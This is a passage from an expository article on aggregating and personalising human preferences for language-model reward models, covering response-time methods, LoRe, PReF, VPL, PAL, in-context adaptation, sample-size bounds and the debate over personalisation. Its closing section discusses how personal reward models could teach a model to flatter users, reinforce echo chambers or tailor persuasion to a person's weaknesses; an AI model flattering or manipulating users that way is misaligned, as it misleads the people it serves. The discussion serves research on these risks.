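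The method was tested on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with each person's ratings turned into one simulated comparison. The six groups were everyone together and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For the worst-served group, the ratio of best to actual utility, where lower is better, averaged 1.08 with the method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving all four coffees at random, with no training, gave 1.12. Nash learning therefore left the worst-served group further from its best utility than random serving did, even though it raised average utility across the population.

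The researchers chose some of the groups because their tastes differed from the average, which favors a method that can tell groups apart. When they repeated the experiment with a language model's ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", their method scored 1.07 and Nash learning scored 1.36. Random answers did much worse there, at 1.74, partly because two of the six were factually wrong and few of the simulated raters liked them best.

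### Response times as a measure of intensity

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording how long each choice takes. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times could indicate how strong each preference is, which a vote does not record.

Their proposal uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological account of quick decisions. Evidence accumulates over time as a random walk with drift v, the difference in utility between the two options. The person chooses the first option if the total reaches b before −b, and the second if it reaches −b first. Without decision times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry, with probability σ(2bv) of choosing the first option.

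Decision times can distinguish cases with identical votes. In this model the average decision time is (b / v) × tanh(bv), which approaches b² as a rater nears indifference. If a pair splits evenly because the raters form two opposed groups with reward gaps of +3 and −3, they take on average about 60% as long as indifferent raters would.

Echenique and colleagues instead use response times to estimate the average preference. They derive a weight for each response time so that a rater's vote (+1 or −1) multiplied by the weight equals, on average, the rater's utility difference v. Averaging these products over all raters gives the population's mean utility difference, even if each rater is anonymous and votes only once. They estimate b from the fastest choices. With unlimited data, the distortion falls to 1.

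This estimate is still zero for equal and exactly opposed groups, because their average preference is zero. The method helps when one side cares more than the other, as with the college-aid chatbot.

On simulated data, the error of an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit stopped shrinking as the sample grew, while the error of the new estimate kept falling. The researchers also used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They compared each estimate's direction with the average of preferences fitted to each person separately. The cosine similarity was about 0.998 with response times (an angle of roughly 4 degrees) and 0.993 to 0.994 without them (roughly 6 degrees), so choices alone already came close to that average on this task.

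The theory requires all raters to be equally cautious, meaning they share the same b. If they don't, the estimate of b converges to the value for the least cautious rater. The method can correct for a fixed delay before the decision begins, but a delay that varies from person to person is an unsolved problem. This matters for chatbot responses, because reading two long answers may take minutes and people read at different speeds. Echenique and colleagues suggest treating length as one more feature of the comparison. Standard datasets for training language models don't record response times, so nobody has tested the method on them. If raters knew that quick choices counted for more, they would have a reason to click before they finished reading.

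## How do models that keep raters apart work, and what do they cost?

When everyone has to use the same model, an aggregation rule can only decide how to divide the loss between two opposed groups. A developer who knows which votes came from the same person can instead learn each person's preferences. Ann's vote for the formal response and Dan's vote for the casual one conflict only as evidence about which response is better, and both are useful for learning what each of them likes.

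### One feature and ten comparisons

Suppose responses differ only in formality, which a new user either likes or dislikes. The user's choices match this taste 80% of the time. If the developer shows the user ten pairs of responses and infers the user's taste from the majority of the choices, the inference is right about 97% of the time and wrong less than 1% of the time. The remaining cases are ties.

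In an evenly split population, grouping choices by user shows two clusters. Users in one cluster picked the formal response about eight times, and users in the other picked it about twice. Pooling everyone's choices merges the clusters into an even split.

With ten comparisons (and a coin toss for ties), the developer predicts the user's next choice 79% of the time, just below the ceiling of 80%. One comparison gives 68%, while a single reward model gets 50% if tastes are evenly split. Real responses differ in many ways, so ten comparisons have to determine many weights. Most designs for modelling raters separately limit the number of weights to be learned for each user.

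### Weights on shared base functions

LoRe and PReF, two methods from 2025, store a short list of weights for each user, as the reward-feature model does. Both assume that a table of rewards with a row for every user and a column for every response has low rank, meaning that a few base functions, mixed in different proportions, can reproduce every row.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing reward model that turns each response into 4,096 numbers. It learns a linear map from those numbers to a few base rewards, along with each rater's weights on those rewards. For a new user, it keeps the map and fits only the weights, which must be zero or more and add up to one, so a user can ignore a base reward but can't reverse it.

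PReF allows a rater's weights on the base functions to be positive or negative. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found that training it from a random start gave unstable results, because the weights and base functions are multiplied together and the loss has many local minima. They therefore start from a singular value decomposition of the votes, which finds the few patterns that best explain a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair. If the votes are +1 and −1, two error-free raters with exactly opposite preferences have rows that are negatives of each other, so a single pattern with opposite weights explains both.

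This requires many people to judge the same pairs. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts and so didn't share pairs to judge. Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model play the users and add votes, bringing the total to 50 votes per prompt. Their PRISM results therefore partly reflect the preferences of simulated users.

PReF also chooses which questions to ask a new user. The uncertainty about the user's reward gap on a pair with feature difference δ is proportional to

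√(δᵀ H⁻¹ δ), where H = βI + Σ σ′(w · δₛ) δₛ δₛᵀ

The sum runs over the pairs the user has already judged, w is the current estimate of the user's weights, and β is a small constant that keeps the estimate stable. H is large in directions that earlier questions have covered, so the next question tests a direction they have missed. The slope σ′ is largest when the two choices are predicted to be equally likely, so questions with predictable answers add little to the sum. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

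*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* criticises both methods for storing a single estimate of each user's weights without recording its reliability. An estimate based on three comparisons then looks as reliable as one based on 300. The criticism is a little unfair to PReF, which does calculate uncertainty to choose its questions.

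### A code inferred from past choices

Variational preference learning (VPL) doesn't fit weights to a new user at all. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train one network, the encoder, to read a handful of a user's past choices and produce a latent code z, a list of numbers that summarises the user's tastes. A second network, the decoder, takes a response together with z and gives a reward. Training maximises

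average log-probability of the user's choices given z − β × KL(q(z | past choices) ‖ p(z))

Here q is the encoder's distribution over codes, p is a standard normal distribution, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the codes close together, so a new user's code is likely to fall in a region the decoder was trained on.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on two simulated users, one who cared about helpfulness and one who cared about honesty. They removed the pairs on which the users agreed, which left a single reward model with nothing to learn. It predicted 50% of the users' choices, while VPL predicted 75%. With four simulated users, VPL reached 61.5%. Barreto and colleagues reproduced the four-user test as closely as they could, and their reward-feature model reached 61.6%.

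The decoder may also learn to ignore the code. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this on both of the harder datasets they examined, where it turned VPL back into a single reward model. They test for it by reversing all of a user's votes, which flips the sign of the code's mean and keeps its spread the same if the encoder works, but leaves both unchanged if the decoder ignores the code.

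Their remedy adds these invented opposites to training and penalises the encoder when the two means don't point in opposite directions. It also splits part of the encoder's output c into

c_d = (c − c_swap) / 2 and c_s = (c + c_swap) / 2

where c_swap is the output for the reversed votes. This is the same arithmetic as the split into opposed and shared components, applied to a user and an imaginary opposite. Kim and Kim report that the method reduces the collapse and predicts choices better. The imaginary user is an odd one, though, since reversing every vote also reverses tastes that nearly everybody shares, such as a liking for answers on the right topic.

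### Ideal points

PAL, a method from 2024, gives each user an ideal point in a space of responses. The closer a response lies to that point, the higher its reward. According to Bose and colleagues, the first version of PAL locates the point by learning a few prototype points for the whole population and storing each user's weights on them. The weights are zero or more and add up to one.

Ideal points can't easily represent exact opposites. Suppose formality is a number x, and two users have ideal points at a and −a. If reward is minus the squared distance, the first user's reward gap between responses x and x′ is

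2a(x − x′) − (x² − x′²)

Only the first term changes sign for the second user, so the two users have opposed tastes in formality but both dislike extremes. PAL could avoid this shared dislike by learning a space in which all responses are equally far from the midpoint between the two users. PAL's second version replaces distance with an inner product, which makes it a special case of the weighted sum.

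### Examples in the prompt

In-context adaptation stores only the user's past choices and gives them to a model along with each new pair. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, May 2026) analyses this method for a transformer with one simplified attention layer. The layer averages the feature differences δ from the past choices, negating δ whenever the user didn't pick y, and multiplies the average by a fixed matrix to estimate the user's reward vector.

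The average doesn't grow in proportion to preference strength. If one feature always differs by one unit between the two options, the average for a user with weight w is tanh(w / 2), which is 0.46 when w is 1 and 0.91 when w is 3. A multiplier that gives the first user the correct weight gives the second a weight of about 2 instead of 3, so the model predicts an 88% probability for a choice the second user makes 95% of the time. Sun and colleagues prove that, for some populations, no amount of data removes this kind of error.

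The obstacle to adapting from votes alone is the fixed matrix, so they go too far in calling such adaptation "fundamentally impossible". Logistic regression on the same votes, which PReF uses, recovers any reward vector if the user makes enough comparisons that cover all the features. Even with a fixed matrix, some errors affect only confidence. If the feature differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, some fixed matrix gets the direction of every user's vector right.

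One solution is to add response times. Under the drift-diffusion model, with the decision boundaries at ±½, the average vote (+1 or −1) divided by twice the average response time equals the reward gap, so averaging no longer understates strong preferences. In simulations, adding response times raised accuracy from 78% to 89% for a new type of user but lowered it from 94% to 88% for familiar types, so response times also added noise.

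### Results on real people

Most tests of these methods use simulated users. The table gives each method's best result with real people who weren't in the training data. Percentages are shares of choices predicted correctly, except for PReF.

| Method | What it stores for each user | Best result with new users | Single reward model on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Weights, zero or more | 71.0% (PRISM) | 61.0% |
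| PReF | Weights of either sign | Users preferred its response 67% of the time | – |
| PAL | Weights that locate an ideal point | 64.9% (Reddit summaries) | 60.0% |
| VPL | A latent code | 62.7% (Reddit summaries) | 64.3% |
| In-context adaptation | Past choices and response times | 70.5% (choices between foods) | – |

LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM is surprisingly large given that new users supplied fewer than four comparisons each on average. The reward-feature model needed about ten from each simulated user to overtake the single reward model, and those users' tastes were far more opposed. PAL and VPL did worse than the single model on the same PRISM test, at 59.0% and 58.2%. Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the published LoRe code. It is unclear whether the error affected LoRe's 71%, so the result needs to be repeated with corrected code.

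The Reddit test shows how the gain over a single reward model can shrink as data accumulate. Bose and colleagues trained on 20 people's comparisons of post summaries, then fitted each method to 20 other people using 50 comparisons from each. When each training rater supplied 100 comparisons, LoRe reached 66.2%, PAL 64.9% and VPL 62.1%, all above the single model's 60.0%. With 150, the single model reached 64.3%, behind LoRe (66.7%) but ahead of PAL (63.8%) and VPL (62.7%). The standard deviation between runs was about one percentage point.

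Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on the five most active raters in the same dataset and found that nearly all, including the single reward model, performed about the same. The exception was a 7-billion-parameter language model given three of the rater's past choices as examples, which performed close to chance.

The PReF figure comes from 28 volunteers. The method learned each volunteer's weights from 15 choices. Each volunteer then made 15 more choices between a default GPT-4o response and a version adjusted to those weights. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate is 57% to 77%. The base functions came from simulated users, so their success with real users is encouraging. But the study didn't compare the adjusted responses with ones adjusted to the average volunteer or to a different volunteer, so some of the gain may come from changes that almost everyone liked.

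The in-context result uses data from an earlier experiment in which 42 people chose between pairs of snacks. Sun and colleagues used each person's ratings of the snacks as features. With 16 past choices from a new group of people, GPT-2 predicted 63.1% of their choices without response times and 70.5% with them. Nobody has shown the same gain for long written answers.

### Many raters or many comparisons?

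A developer with money for 10,000 comparisons could hire ten people for 1,000 each or 1,000 people for ten each. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound that favors the second plan. Let m be the number of raters and n the number of comparisons from each. For a given model, with losses capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the difference between its loss on the training data and its loss on the whole population is at most

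(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W / n + B))]

W is the variance of the loss within one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters. B is the variance between raters of their average loss. The number g depends on how certain the developer wants to be, and is 3.7 for 95% certainty.

Collecting more comparisons from each rater shrinks W / n but doesn't change B. As n grows without limit, the bound approaches a value that depends on m, which is roughly √(2gB / m) when there are many raters. Similarly, asking ten people more questions in an opinion poll doesn't make them more representative.

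The budget rule follows from the variance of the average loss, which is (W / n + B) / m, or W / (mn) + B / m. The total mn is fixed, so only the second term differs between plans, and it is smallest when m is as large as possible. The next table shows the bound for 10,000 comparisons, with W = 0.04 and B = 0.01 as an example.

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.273 |
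| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

With ten raters, even an unlimited number of comparisons leaves the bound at 0.273.

Barreto and colleagues conclude that one comparison per rater is best, though they recognise that this isn't always feasible. Following this rule literally would defeat the purpose of modelling raters separately, because a single vote can't be linked to anything else the rater likes. The rule comes from a bound on how well the training loss represents the population, which doesn't count the comparisons needed to work out each rater's tastes. Barreto and colleagues apply the bound to a model that adapts to each rater by treating the adaptation as part of the model, so each rater has to supply those comparisons as well. A sensible plan is therefore to hire as many people as possible and ask each one only enough questions to work out their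 tastes, perhaps 10 or 20.

### When raters agree

A second version of the bound covers the model that training selects, and it grows with the number of models that training could have selected. A class of models that can treat users differently includes every model that treats them alike, plus many more. If all users have the same preferences, the larger class can't achieve a lower loss, and it generally needs more data to reach the same loss.

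The one-feature example shows the same effect. A single reward model learns the majority's taste, so it is 80% accurate for new users who share that taste and 20% accurate for those who don't. A personal model has to infer each new user's taste from that user's own comparisons.

| Users who share the majority's taste | Accuracy of the single reward model | Comparisons a personal model needs to do better |
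|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 68% | 3 |
| 95% | 77% | 7 |
| 100% | 80% | It never does |

The harm comes from starting with no assumption about a new user's taste. If the developer assumes that a new user is 95% likely to share the majority's taste, the prediction changes only when votes against that taste outnumber votes for it by three. On average, such a model can't do worse than the single reward model. PReF's penalty doesn't provide this protection, because it pulls a new user's weights toward zero, which means indifference. Li, Zhou and colleagues' method comes closer to providing it, because it trains on each choice twice, once as the user's own and once as a generic user's. It was the most accurate method on all three datasets that Dong and colleagues tested.

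### From a personal reward to a personal response

A personal reward model only scores responses, so the developer still needs a way to produce responses that score well. Training a language model for every user would cost too much. If each personal reward is a weighted sum of base functions, the developer can train one language model per base function and mix the models, or generate several responses and pick the one with the highest personal score, which multiplies the computation needed for each answer. Poddar and colleagues train one policy that takes the latent code as an input.

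That policy needs rewards on a common scale, but comparisons don't provide one, and in practice rewards varied widely in size between codes. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each reward with the average chance that the user would prefer the response to others in the data, which is a Borda count with a single voter.

Training a reward model on one user's choices can also damage abilities that every user needs. Dong and colleagues took a reward model trained for safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' choices. For simulated users with strongly divergent tastes, the model got better at predicting the user's choices but up to 20% worse on safety and reasoning tests. For the real Reddit raters, safety and reasoning results stayed roughly stable. Further training on any narrow dataset can erase abilities, so the decline may not be specific to personalisation. A control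 trained on the pooled choices of the same simulated users would help settle this.

### Should models learn personal preferences?

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that pooled training serves an average user who doesn't exist. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that doesn't match their preferences on any of the three. If 60% of people share the majority's taste on each of three independent features, only 22% share it on all three. Gârbacea also argues that personalisation can help minorities without making the majority worse off, and that satisfied users of today's models don't know how much better a personalised model could suit them.

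The strongest argument against this position is that the benefit is too small to justify the risks. Tests on held-out choices show at least part of what users are missing, which for real people has usually been little, as on Community Alignment. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, but that benchmark covers tasks such as writing headlines in a person's style, which is different from resolving opposed preferences. The risks grow as a model learns more about its user. If so, a developer should improve the model everyone shares and let users ask for the style they want.

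However, averages can hide people who gain a lot. One of Dong and colleagues' eight simulated users agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The single reward model failed for this user, but a model trained only on the user's own choices succeeded. In a simulation by Shenfeld and colleagues, asking for a style worked less well than PReF. Responses based on instructions that PRISM's participants had written for themselves beat the default 62% of the time, while PReF reached 77% after five comparisons. Language models judged the responses, so real users might have rated the two methods differently.

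**Flattery and echo chambers.** A reward model fitted to one person's choices can't tell whether the person liked an answer because it was right or because it agreed with them. Pooling gives some protection here. If Ann rewards answers that support one party and Dan rewards answers that support the other, their votes cancel, and what remains is whatever both value, such as accuracy. A personal model keeps exactly the part that pooling removes. (Pooling doesn't protect against general praise, which most people enjoy.)

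Gârbacea accepts that personalised models could trap users in their current views, or gradually shift those views for someone else's benefit. She replies that developers can require a diversity of viewpoints and that many users don't want to hear only views like their own. She adds that pooled models also affect opinion, citing a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. That is a fair warning about uniformity, but a model that treats everyone alike can't tailor its persuasion to one person's weaknesses. She offers no test of how well a diversity requirement would work.

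Some users will prefer false answers or help with hurting others. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which a model freely adapts its tone, length, format and technical level to each user but keeps factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for everyone. Value-laden topics fall in between and require safeguards.

Weighted sums seem to suit this plan. Barreto and colleagues point out that a developer could add handmade features for safety or factuality and fix their weights for all users. But a fixed weight doesn't guarantee that an accurate response will score highest. If accuracy adds 1 to a response's reward and a user's other tastes subtract 3, an inaccurate response that avoids the penalty still scores higher. A firm limit requires a separate check that rejects inaccurate responses whatever their score. Learned features may also mix style with substance, so a weight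 meant to reward a confident tone also rewards unsupported claims. LoRe's rule against negative weights helps only if no base function already rewards falsehood.

**Privacy.** A record of someone's choices can reveal their politics, health or sexual orientation even if they never mention these. Gârbacea recommends collecting less data and letting users inspect, correct and delete their profiles. Some designs make this easier than others. Users can read and edit a few weights if the base functions have clear meanings, and Barreto and colleagues note that the weights could be fitted locally, away from the developer's central computers. In-context adaptation requires the choices themselves. Even a few weights can reveal something about a user, since the taste for cultural and spiritual reflections in Community Alignment varied with people's politics.

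Some answers must be the same for everyone. If every user has a different model, regulators can't easily check how it behaves, and two people who ask about the same medicine may get different warnings. Gârbacea again proposes keeping such content outside personalisation, with limits set through public deliberation that people can contest. But people disagree about where those limits belong, as the DICES raters did about which conversations were safe. Setting one limit for everybody means combining opposed judgments, so the developer still needs an aggregation rule. Bounded personalisation also gives users the most freedom over style, where real raters' opposition has been mild, and the least over politics and values, where it can be severe.
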